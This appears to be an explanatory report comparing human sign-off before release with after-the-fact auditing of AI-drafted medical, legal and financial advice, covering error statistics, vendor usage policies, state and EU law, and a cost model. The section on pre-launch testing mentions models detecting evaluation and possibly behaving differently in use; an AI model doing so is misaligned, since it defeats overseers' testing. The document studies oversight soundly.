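# Human sign-off before release and after-the-fact evaluation of AI advice in medicine, law and finance

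## What the two safeguards are and how they differ

People now put medical, legal and financial questions to language models, and many professionals use the same models to write first versions of their answers to clients. These answers can be wrong in ways the client cannot notice. Organisations that give such advice can use qualified people to guard against these errors in two main ways. In *sign-off before release*, a qualified person reads the model's answer and approves, edits or rejects it before the client sees it. In *after-the-fact evaluation*, the answers go straight to clients, and people or software judge them later from logs, samples, complaints or outcomes. An unreleased answer is a *draft*, and the professional who judges an answer, before or after release, is the *reviewer*.

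Roughly the same pair often goes by other names. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses "human in the loop" when staff review an output before using it, and "human on the loop" when the system acts first and staff look afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone halts or overrides a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone studies data from many cases to prevent future harm.

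### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model is a computer program that produces text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train the model by running it over billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. In post-training, they refine it with further examples and with rewards for desirable answers. They then add other components, such as a chat window or web access, to make the product people use. This process does not require the model to look up a fact before stating it, although developers can add a search tool.

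*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to both stages of training. A model that has processed enough text spells well because spelling follows rules, but no rule predicts a stranger's birthday. If the date appears once or never in the training text, the model has no pattern to go by, though it can still produce a date in the right format. By the paper's analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

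Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so developers who tune a model for such tests are training it to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will make false statements on some inputs. On that view, an organisation can manage and disclose errors but never eliminate them.

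### One answer from question to audit

A patient who takes verapamil, a heart and blood-pressure drug, has caught Covid-19. She asks through her clinic's website whether she can also take the antiviral Paxlovid. The model drafts a courteous reply: the two drugs do not interact. That is false, as Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, explain. Ritonavir, a component of Paxlovid, slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, and her blood pressure can fall dangerously. (ChatGPT gave this same wrong answer when researchers put the question to it.)

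Software can check the draft before any person reads it. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) designed such a check at Stanford, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. A second language model receives the patient's message, the draft, details from the record and up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. It first decides whether the draft contains an error. If so, it assigns the error to one or more of 59 categories and gives a justification. This check can warn the reviewer, but it is not sign-off, because no qualified person has yet judged the answer.

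The next step is sign-off, when a physician or pharmacist opens the message and the draft, and either recognises the interaction and rewrites the reply or is in a hurry and approves it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, calls this clinician the "final filter" and warns that people tend to watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. (A later section covers which errors clinicians miss.) Some organisations make sign-off compulsory. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital where the responsible clinician always reviews the output. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* proposes a routing rule for primary care under which no message reaches a patient without a documented human review.

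The two safeguards differ in whether the check comes before or after the clinic releases the answer. A borderline case is CataractBot, the chatbot for cataract patients described in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024). It sends its answer to the patient at once and asks the operating doctor whether the answer is accurate and complete. If the doctor says no, the patient gets an alert to wait for a correction. If the doctor has not verified the answer within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor. This is after-the-fact evaluation, even though a doctor looks at every medical answer, because the patient has already read the answer by then. Its *detection delay*, the time between the release of a faulty answer and its discovery, is short.

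The patient on verapamil may take both drugs that evening or ask a pharmacist first. If her blood pressure drops, she may not connect the dizziness with the clinic's message. The clinic learns of the outcome only if she reports it or someone looks for it in her chart. The log, however, has been recording the exchange since she typed her question. The records that Chen and colleagues used contained messages like hers alongside the model's draft and the clinician's edited reply, with the times and departments.

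After-the-fact evaluation starts from that log. Weeks later, an auditor or an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades another model's answers) reads a batch of released answers. If the batch includes this answer and the auditor recognises the error, the clinic can warn the patient, look for other patients who received similar advice, and bar the model from questions about drug combinations or suspend it.

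### Counting errors, catches and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well either safeguard works. The *error rate* is the share of answers that contain an error of a stated seriousness. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty answers that a reviewer or an automatic check identifies as faulty. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound answers wrongly judged faulty. The scheme comes from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to the people who oversee AI. Medical papers call the catch rate "sensitivity", and their "specificity" is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

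Suppose a clinic's model writes 1,000 drafts, 10 of them faulty, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic.)

| | Judged faulty, held back | Judged sound, released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sound drafts | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| All drafts | about 54 | about 946 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches four faulty answers and misses six, which go out to clients. The reviewer also holds up about 50 sound answers, or about 12 for each error caught. If the reviewer corrects the four faulty drafts properly, the error rate among the answers clients receive falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

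The *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the model's, is about 95% here. A reviewer who approved every draft unread would have an agreement rate of 100% and be correct on about 99% of the drafts, more than the careful reviewer, but would catch no faults. When faults are rare, neither agreement nor overall accuracy shows whether sign-off is stopping any of them.

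Now let the clinic release all 1,000 answers and have the same reviewer read them a month later. All ten faulty answers reach clients. The reviewer marks about 54 answers as faulty, which suggests an error rate of 5.4% when the true rate is 1%. But if the clinic knows the reviewer's own rates, it can correct the figure:

error rate = (share marked faulty − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

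The unrounded share of 5.35% gives 0.35 ÷ 35, or 1%. This estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the clinic believes that rate is 4.5% when it is really 5%, the estimate more than doubles, to 2.4%. Still, an imperfect reader can produce a usable estimate for the whole set if somebody has measured the reader's error rates. No formula can do this for a single answer, so the clinic can work out that about ten of its thousand patients got bad advice but can't identify them.

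So the two safeguards do different jobs even when the same person performs both. Sign-off can keep the false reply about verapamil from reaching this patient. After-the-fact evaluation measures how often the model errs, on which questions and for which patients. Some faults can be detected only across many replies. Gaube and colleagues give the examples of model drift, a gradual loss of performance over time, and unfairness between groups.

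Sign-off also leaves records, but they are not enough on their own to work out an error rate. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that when a clinician sends a draft unedited, the draft may have been accurate, or the clinician may not have checked it carefully. To find out which, someone has to judge the released answers again, which is after-the-fact evaluation of the sign-off itself.

### Outcomes, waiting and responsibility

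A reviewer at sign-off has only the question, the record and professional knowledge, while an auditor can often find out how the case ended. Knowing the outcome helps most where the right answer emerges slowly, as with a diagnosis that later tests confirm or overturn, but it also distorts judgement. *Investigators are human too*, on inquiries into patient-safety incidents, describes outcome bias, in which people assign more responsibility for a decision when it ended badly, and hindsight bias, in which a past event seems to have been predictable. Outcomes are also an unreliable measure of the quality of advice, since a patient can ignore a dangerous answer and come to no harm, or follow a sound one and fall ill anyway. An auditor can limit these biases by grading the answer before opening the chart.

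Sign-off makes every client wait, including the 990 in the example whose drafts were sound. After-the-fact evaluation makes nobody wait, but it exposes everybody to the model's full error rate until someone finds the fault. If the clinic sends 1,000 answers a day, and all ten daily errors come from one recurring fault that auditors find and repair after two weeks, 140 patients will have received faulty advice. Under sign-off alone, six faulty answers a day reach patients, or 84 in the same two weeks. But if nobody uses the reviewers' corrections to repair the model, the six a day continue and the total passes 140 on the 24th day. Which total matters more depends on whether a late correction can undo the harm, as it can for a misfiled form but not for a patient who has already collapsed.

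The choice of safeguard also affects who is legally responsible for the advice. Etkin and Joralemon explain the American position using the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug manufacturer meets its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the prescriber. If a clinician independently assesses the model's advice before it reaches the patient, the doctrine may still protect the AI's developer from failure-to-warn claims, and the clinician is responsible for the advice under ordinary malpractice law. If the model advises the patient directly, the basis for that protection is gone, and the courts have not settled what replaces it. An audit a month later does not make the auditor an intermediary, because the auditor did not approve the answer before the patient acted on it.

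A lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) noted that several US states make the medical professional ultimately responsible for approving or rejecting an AI recommendation, and that many vendors' contracts require a physician's sign-off and disclaim liability broadly. California's AB 3030 exempts AI-written clinical messages from a mandatory disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed them (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Rules like these give organisations a reason to have someone sign off on every answer, regardless of how many errors the review catches. Gaube and colleagues warn that when the arrangement is poor, people are responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

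### Testing, live supervision and tools for professionals

Both safeguards deal with answers to real clients, unlike testing before launch, in which developers or buyers grade the model's replies to prepared questions and no client depends on them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why good test results do not guarantee good performance in use. Testers work in controlled conditions, real users behave in ways the testers did not foresee, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Silent deployment comes closest to real use. The model drafts replies to actual patients' messages and the software logs them, but this is still a test because neither patients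 nor clinicians see the drafts.

Live supervision means that someone watches a conversation as it happens and can interrupt it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used it for AMIE, a Google chatbot that took patients' histories before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician followed each chat through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, and was told to interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, if the patient was seriously distressed about the AI, if the chat contained anything that could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. Nobody approved AMIE's messages before the patient read them, so the supervisor could only prevent later ones. Brodeur and colleagues separately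 reviewed patients' charts eight weeks after the visit to learn the final diagnoses, which no supervisor could have known during the chat.

The last neighbouring case is a tool that only the professional sees, such as an alert in the prescribing software that warns a doctor about verapamil and Paxlovid. The doctor weighs the alert and writes the advice. There is no draft addressed to the patient, so there is nothing to sign off. The same is true when a lawyer reads a model's research memo and then composes a letter. If the lawyer pastes the memo into the letter, the text becomes a draft and must be reviewed as one. Poursoltan and colleagues use "human in the loop" both for a clinician who reviews a risk score and for a clinician who reviews a reply written for a patient, but only the second is signing off before release.

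## What AI companies' policies and general laws require

Clinics, law firms and financial advisers that use a model to write to clients usually pay for access to one from a company such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Google (Gemini). They must accept the company's usage policy, which can be stricter than local law. The three companies have quite different rules on who must check an answer.

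### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since 12 November 2026, comes closest to requiring sign-off before release, with a rule on what the company calls high-risk recommendations. In medicine, the rule covers answers that diagnose a condition, suggest starting, stopping or changing a treatment, or interpret someone's symptoms or test results to guide their care. In law, it covers advice about an individual's own rights or case, and documents the model prepares for that person to sign or file. In finance, it covers personalised recommendations on particular investments, advice on someone's own taxes, and tax returns.

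A qualified person must "meaningfully review" every such recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it, and must have the authority to change it. A qualified reviewer has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the advice. The client must also be told that AI helped produce the advice, whether or not a professional has checked it.

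CataractBot sends patients an answer at once and asks a doctor to check it afterwards, so it would break this rule whenever its answer amounted to medical advice on the patient's own case. A firm that only audited its chatbot's answers every week would also break the rule, however thorough the audits. Anthropic does not require customers to evaluate answers after delivering them, so a clinic could comply for years without learning how often its model errs or how many errors its reviewers miss.

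An early version of Anthropic's policy already required a qualified professional to review content for consumers "prior to dissemination". The company presented the 2026 changes to its high-risk rules as a clarification, in an announcement quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026).

Businesses will care most about the exemptions. General information, such as how a treatment works or what a law provides, needs no review as long as the model does not apply it to the client's circumstances. The exemptions also cover explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given, internal drafts and research that the client does not receive as advice, and business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual. An insurer may also pay a claim, or approve care that a clinician has ordered, without prior review, because the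 decision wholly favours the client. This last exemption rightly excludes reassuring advice, such as "the two drugs do not interact", because such advice can harm the client if it is wrong.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* applied the requirements to outputs that consumers see and not to dealings between businesses. The requirements now depend on whether an individual receives a recommendation about their own affairs. Such recommendations are easily confused with general information. "Does Paxlovid raise the level of verapamil in the blood?" is a request for general information and "Can I take Paxlovid with my verapamil?" is a request for medical advice, but a patient who takes verapamil will rely on either answer.

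### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to build or offer tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI does not define appropriate involvement. A doctor who approves each message would surely satisfy the rule, and one who designs the chatbot's instructions and audits a sample of its answers each month might too. The wording therefore leaves room for after-the-fact evaluation without requiring it.

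OpenAI also prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include medicine, law and finance. Its examples are decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to services. An AI agent that filed a client's tax return without human review would presumably break this rule. It is less clear whether advice counts, since the client can ignore it.

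Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars customers from letting a model make automated decisions "without human supervision" in fields such as healthcare, finance and law if those decisions materially harm someone's rights. It does not require a supervisor to approve each output. It covers decisions rather than advice, and a reply to a client's question is usually not a decision.

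Developers who use Gemini through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to the model, face a much stricter medical rule. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar them from using the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, even with a pharmacist's approval. For law and finance, the terms only warn against relying on the service for professional advice. The terms do not govern Google Cloud, the company's separate platform for businesses, so a hospital that uses Gemini there works under a different contract.

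The clinic whose patient asked about verapamil and Paxlovid would therefore have to design its service to fit its AI supplier's policy. If it used Claude, a clinician would have to approve the reply before it was sent. If it used an OpenAI model, it could perhaps send the reply immediately, provided a doctor was suitably involved in the service in some other way. It could not offer the service at all through the Gemini API.

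### What the companies can enforce

A model company can see what a customer's software sends to the model and what the model returns, but it normally cannot see what happens next. For example, any record of whether a pharmacist reviewed a draft, and for how long, is in the clinic's own system.

The companies' known enforcement methods mostly address misuse that is visible in the text. Anthropic has a team that monitors use of its models and can warn customers or limit or terminate their access. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that total includes bans for breaches of any of its terms, such as use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't measure how many customers lost access for sending out unreviewed advice. According to the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated detection and human review,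 notifies violators, restricts those who violate the policy repeatedly and allows appeals. For paid use of the Gemini API, Google logs prompts and responses for a limited period to find violations.

OpenAI can also withdraw access, subject to appeal. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications, according to the changelog attached to its policies. The company then dropped the wait, and in November 2022 it stopped requiring registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. It thus replaced approval of whole applications before release with checks on applications already in use.

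Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's commentary on Anthropic's changes, questions whether the company's safety teams can police such terms and whether contracts are an adequate substitute for government regulation. That doubt seems justified for the review rule, because routine monitoring of prompts could not establish that nobody read a message, though an investigation after a complaint could. The rule probably has more effect through liability, since a customer who ignored it would have to explain the breach in court.

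### The same models without a reviewer

Anyone can ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini the same questions directly, and no professional reads the answer first. ChatGPT's false reply about verapamil and Paxlovid was one such answer.

OpenAI's rule caused confusion when it appeared in October 2025. The wording at the time prohibited "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional, and many users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* corrected the rumour, and *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, told businesses that the tools would work as before. The November 2026 wording deals with the confusion by addressing people who build or offer tools for others. Anthropic's rule has a similar effect. It binds the people who submit inputs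 to Claude, and a woman who asks about her own medication is not advising anyone else. The rule does not require Anthropic to have a doctor read Claude's reply to her.

The companies give different reasons for the strict and permissive parts of this arrangement. In 2024, Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* justified the extra measures by saying that organisations use its models for decisions that can have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. OpenAI stresses users' control over how they use its tools and holds that people should be able to make decisions about their own lives. These reasons can be compatible, because a person who consults a chatbot has chosen the source and can discount its output, while a patient who gets a message from her clinic assumes that the clinic vouches for it.

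Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the disclaimers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way to shift the burden of a claim onto users. Baker Donelson also read OpenAI's revision as an attempt to limit liability. But Brenda Leong, a lawyer Bloomberg Government interviewed, said people bear some responsibility for understanding that a machine is not their lawyer or doctor.

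The mismatch in protection matters more than the companies' motive. The verapamil error is as dangerous in the ChatGPT app as in a clinic's message, and the clinic at least has the patient's prescriptions on file. If the model's errors make a reviewer necessary, a person asking alone has a greater need for one. But no company could find enough doctors and lawyers to approve the answer to every consumer question, so requiring sign-off for consumer assistants would in practice mean refusing many questions, including ones the model would have answered well. For these products, the realistic safeguards are testing before launch and after-the-fact evaluation by the company.

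### Two state laws that turn on review

Much of the law on professional advice applies to a single profession, as with lawyers' duties to the courts or the rules on how broker-dealers supervise communications with investors. California and Illinois have passed laws that make the legal status of an AI-written text depend on whether a licensed person has reviewed it.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human provider. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email and stay on the screen throughout an online chat. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills. A provider can omit the disclaimer and instructions if a licensed or certified health professional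 has "read and reviewed" the message.

AB 3030 lets a clinic choose between having a professional read the message and warning the patient, so it does not require sign-off. The statute does not define reading or reviewing, set a minimum time, or require a record of changes. If a doctor approves messages after a glance, the patient gets neither a real check nor the warning that might have led her to ask a pharmacist. A California clinic that uses Claude cannot take full advantage of the exemption, because Anthropic requires disclosure of AI's part in medical advice even after review.

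Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or mental states, or communicate with clients therapeutically. AI may generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. It may also help with notes and scheduling, but the professional needs the client's written consent before using it to record or transcribe a session. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

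The Act requires human sign-off on plans and bans unsupervised conversation. A company could not comply by letting a therapy chatbot talk to clients and auditing the transcripts afterwards, however good the audits. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so its application to "wellness" chatbots could be disputed. As in California, the legislature did not define what a review involves. Utah, by contrast, has waived some of its rules so that companies can test AI prescribing.

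### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate provisions for human oversight and later monitoring of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to scrutinise a machine's suggestions less than one's own work), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve each answer, so a hospital could comply by having a supervisor who watches many conversations and can intervene.

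Article 72 requires after-the-fact evaluation. The provider must follow a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. This data could include clients' complaints and hospitals' logs. The Act does not specify how large a sample the provider must use or how quickly it must detect problems.

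The Act covers only some professional advice. Its list of sensitive uses, Annex III, includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, prices their life or health insurance, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. It also includes systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not a law firm's chatbot for clients or one that recommends funds to an investor. The Act separately covers medical chatbots if they count as medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which depends on the purpose the manufacturer declares. A tool sold to diagnose patients will often qualify, whereas a general assistant whose maker disclaims medical use probably will not.

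Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a guide to the amendments by the law firm Cooley, lists medical devices among these products. Systems on the market before their deadline are exempt from the duties until their makers significantly change the design.

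Article 72 seems to have no systems to apply to before December 2027. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments did not postpone its chapter. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. The European Union has also dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

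The balance between the two safeguards may shift further for medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements. It may limit Article 14, on human oversight, but not Article 72, on post-market monitoring. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to tell users of any newly launched chatbot that they are talking to an AI, as Cooley notes.

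Few of these rules demand both safeguards or explain what a review consists of:

| Rule | Sign-off on each answer | Evaluation after release | Definition of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high-risk recommendations | Required | Not required | Partial: "meaningful", by a qualified person who can change the answer |
| OpenAI, licensed advice | Not expressly; "appropriate involvement" | Not required | None |
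| Google, automated decisions | Not required; human supervision | Not required | None |
| California AB 3030 | Optional; removes the disclaimer | Not required | None beyond "read and reviewed" |
| Illinois therapy law | Required for recommendations and treatment plans | Not required | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not required; oversight during use | Not required | Lists what overseers must be able to do |
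| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Not required | Required of the provider | Not applicable |

### Can a nominal reviewer satisfy the rules?

A clinician who clicks "approve" on every message without opening it breaks Anthropic's rule and, in California, loses the exemption from the disclaimer requirement. But the clinic's records will show that a licensed person approved each message before release, just as they would if the clinician had read it.

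Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can get around such a rule by adding an official who barely reviews the output. Others protected the official's discretion to overrule the machine or demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that these fail as well, because the evidence shows that people oversee algorithms poorly even when they try. They defer to wrong recommendations and overrule right ones, and neither training nor explanations of the machine's output have reliably fixed this. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they make a faulty tool look safe and let its vendor blame the reviewer.

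If Green is right, stricter wording will not fix the rules in the table. The word "meaningfully" rules out approval by a clinician who never opens the message, but not by one who reads it attentively and still wrongly believes that the drugs are safe together. Article 14 envisages that overseers will be aware of automation bias, but people who are aware of it can still defer to the AI.

His evidence does not fully apply to professional advice. Many of the algorithms he had in mind produce scores, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A judge cannot look up the right answer for such a score, whereas a pharmacist can look up verapamil and Paxlovid. There is more reason to hope that review works when a draft contains claims a professional can verify, though a busy clinician may not verify them.

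Other scholars accept much of the evidence but still support human review. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may be there for reasons other than catching errors, such as taking responsibility, treating the client with dignity or slowing the process down. They want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs the person is meant to do and to equip the person for it. This is a fair reply to the claim that a reviewer who misses errors is useless, but it does not help the patient on verapamil, who needs someone to notice the error. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes checks on them.

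Green proposes that a government agency show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the tool is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then submit the case to public review. The same test would require a clinic to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. A regulator could ask for that number without reading any patient's messages. Neither AB 3030 nor the Illinois law requires a clinic or therapist to produce it, and Anthropic does not ask its customers for it.

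## How to decide which answers need sign-off

A supplier's policy or a statute sometimes requires sign-off. Where neither does, an organisation has to weigh the errors a reviewer would stop against the cost of the review. It should do this separately for each kind of question, since one clinic's chatbot may answer questions about both parking and drug doses.

### Harm, reversibility and time

Whether an answer needs sign-off depends first on the worst error the model could plausibly make on that kind of question. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data-protection regulator (PDPC), offers a grid with the severity of harm on one axis and its probability on the other. In its example, an online shop recommends food products automatically. A bad recommendation does little harm because customers decide for themselves what to buy, so nobody needs to check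 it.

How serious an error is depends on what the client will do with the answer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sorts errors made by document-reading software into five severity classes. A wrong date might belong in the middle class if it only affects a search index, but in the most serious class if it sets a filing deadline.

The next consideration is whether the harm is reversible. The EU AI Act uses reversibility as one criterion for deciding which uses of AI are high-risk. Under its Article 7 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Utah's Office of AI Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is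 less willing to test AI where harm is greater and harder to undo.

Even a reversible error can do lasting damage if nobody finds it in time. Whoever decides which answers need sign-off has to compare how long an error would take to find with how soon the client or patient will act on the answer. An auditor who reads the previous week's answers every Monday can stop a mistaken tax return that is due in a month, but can't stop a patient from taking the wrong tablet on Thursday night.

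### Error rate, volume and what a reviewer can see

The organisation has to measure the error rate on its own questions, counting only errors serious enough to matter. Sign-off is then possible only if reviewers can keep up with the number of answers. PDPC describes Grab, a ride-hailing company that assigns more than 5,000 trips a minute without human approval. Few advice services are that busy, but a much smaller load can overwhelm a handful of pharmacists.

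In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) modelled how drafts queue for human review. In their formula, the average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use. That factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 when they are busy 95% of the time. As the queue grows, each minute of checking also delays more drafts, so a reviewer who is trying to keep the whole queue short will rationally let more through unread, and the catch rate falls even as the wait lengthens.

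Waiting for sign-off can also do harm. A patient with worsening symptoms may lose hours, and an impatient one may ask a public chatbot, whose answers nobody reviews.

Finally, the decision depends on whether a reviewer could detect the error. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before, and that some errors would survive any length of review. Suppose a patient forgets to mention a medicine she buys without a prescription. The draft may be right for the facts she gave, and the pharmacist who approves it has done nothing wrong, but the advice is still dangerous. Sign-off does little to prevent errors like this unless the reviewer can ask the patient questions.

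### A simple cost model

A short formula can combine most of these considerations. It needs seven quantities:

- *p*, the error rate
- *s*, the catch rate
- *H*, the average loss when a faulty answer reaches a client
- *c*, the cost of one review
- *d*, the cost of delay per answer
- *f*, the share of released answers that someone audits later
- *r*, the share of the loss that a later catch can still avert

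If a professional signs off on every answer, each one costs *c* for the review and *d* for the wait. The reviewer misses a share 1 − *s* of the faulty drafts, so the expected loss from errors is *p*(1 − *s*)*H*. The total per answer is:

c + d + p(1 − s)H

If the organisation instead releases everything and audits a share *f*, it pays *f·c* per answer for audits and nothing for delay. All the faulty answers reach clients, at an expected loss of *pH*. The auditors read a share *f* of them, recognise a share *s* of those, and avert a share *r* of the loss each time. The total is:

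f·c + pH(1 − s·f·r)

Sign-off is the better choice when its total is lower, which simplifies to:

**p·s·H·(1 − f·r) > c·(1 − f) + d**

The left side is the harm that sign-off prevents, minus what the audits would have recovered anyway. The right side is the cost of the extra reviews and the waiting. The derivation assumes that auditors cost the same as reviewers and catch the same share of errors, that nobody audits answers after sign-off, and that reviewers properly correct every error they catch.

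This example assumes an error rate of 0.5%, a catch rate of 35%, audits of 10% of answers, a 30% chance of averting the loss when an error is caught late, and costs of $8 per review and $2 per answer for delay. These figures are illustrative; a later section gives catch rates measured among clinicians. The right side is $9.20. If the average error costs the client $20,000, the left side is about $34 and sign-off is the better choice, but if the average error costs $2,000, the left side is about $3.40 and sign-off isn't worth its cost.

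*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* has the published rule closest to this formula, which is to review an item when the probability that it is correct is below 1 − r_H − c/L. Here r_H is the chance that the item is still wrong after review, and L is the loss from an error. Without audits or delay, both rules are to review when *p·s·H* exceeds *c*.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies a simpler rule to AI answers, which is to review an answer whenever the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from a fault. This rule assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. If a review costs $8 and a fault causes a $2,000 loss, the threshold is 0.4%, so the rule would recommend sign-off for a model with an error rate of 0.5%. But a reviewer who misses 65% of faults would prevent only $3.50 of harm per answer on average,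 which is less than the $8 cost of the review.

### Which input matters most

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, before the two options cost the same.

| Input | Value used | Break-even if an error costs $20,000 | Break-even if an error costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | 0.5% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Catch rate, s | 35% | 9.5% | 95% |
| Cost of a review, c | $8 | $35.50 | $1.55 |
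| Cost of delay, d | $2 | $26.75 | None; sign-off loses even without delay |
| Loss averted by a late catch, r | 30% | None; sign-off always wins | None; sign-off always loses |
| Share audited, f | 10% | None; sign-off always wins | 94% |

Whether sign-off is worthwhile depends most on the loss per error. The benefit of sign-off is the product of the error rate, the catch rate and the loss per error, so doubling any of them doubles the benefit. But the catch rate cannot triple from 35%, while the loss can range from a few dollars for a misfiled form to millions for a death. With the other figures as above, sign-off breaks even when the loss per error is about $5,400.

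*H* is an average, so rare disasters can make up most of it. If one faulty answer in 100 costs $500,000 and the other 99 cost $400 each, the average is about $5,400, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the one disaster. An organisation will greatly underestimate *H* if it relies on its ordinary complaints.

Reversibility has little effect in the table because only a tenth of the answers are audited. It matters much more when someone reads every answer soon after release. If *f* is 100%, the organisation pays for every review either way, and sign-off is better whenever *p·s·H*·(1 − *r*) exceeds the cost of delay. This also explains the 94% in the last row. A firm that intends to read nearly every answer should usually do so before release.

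### What the model leaves out

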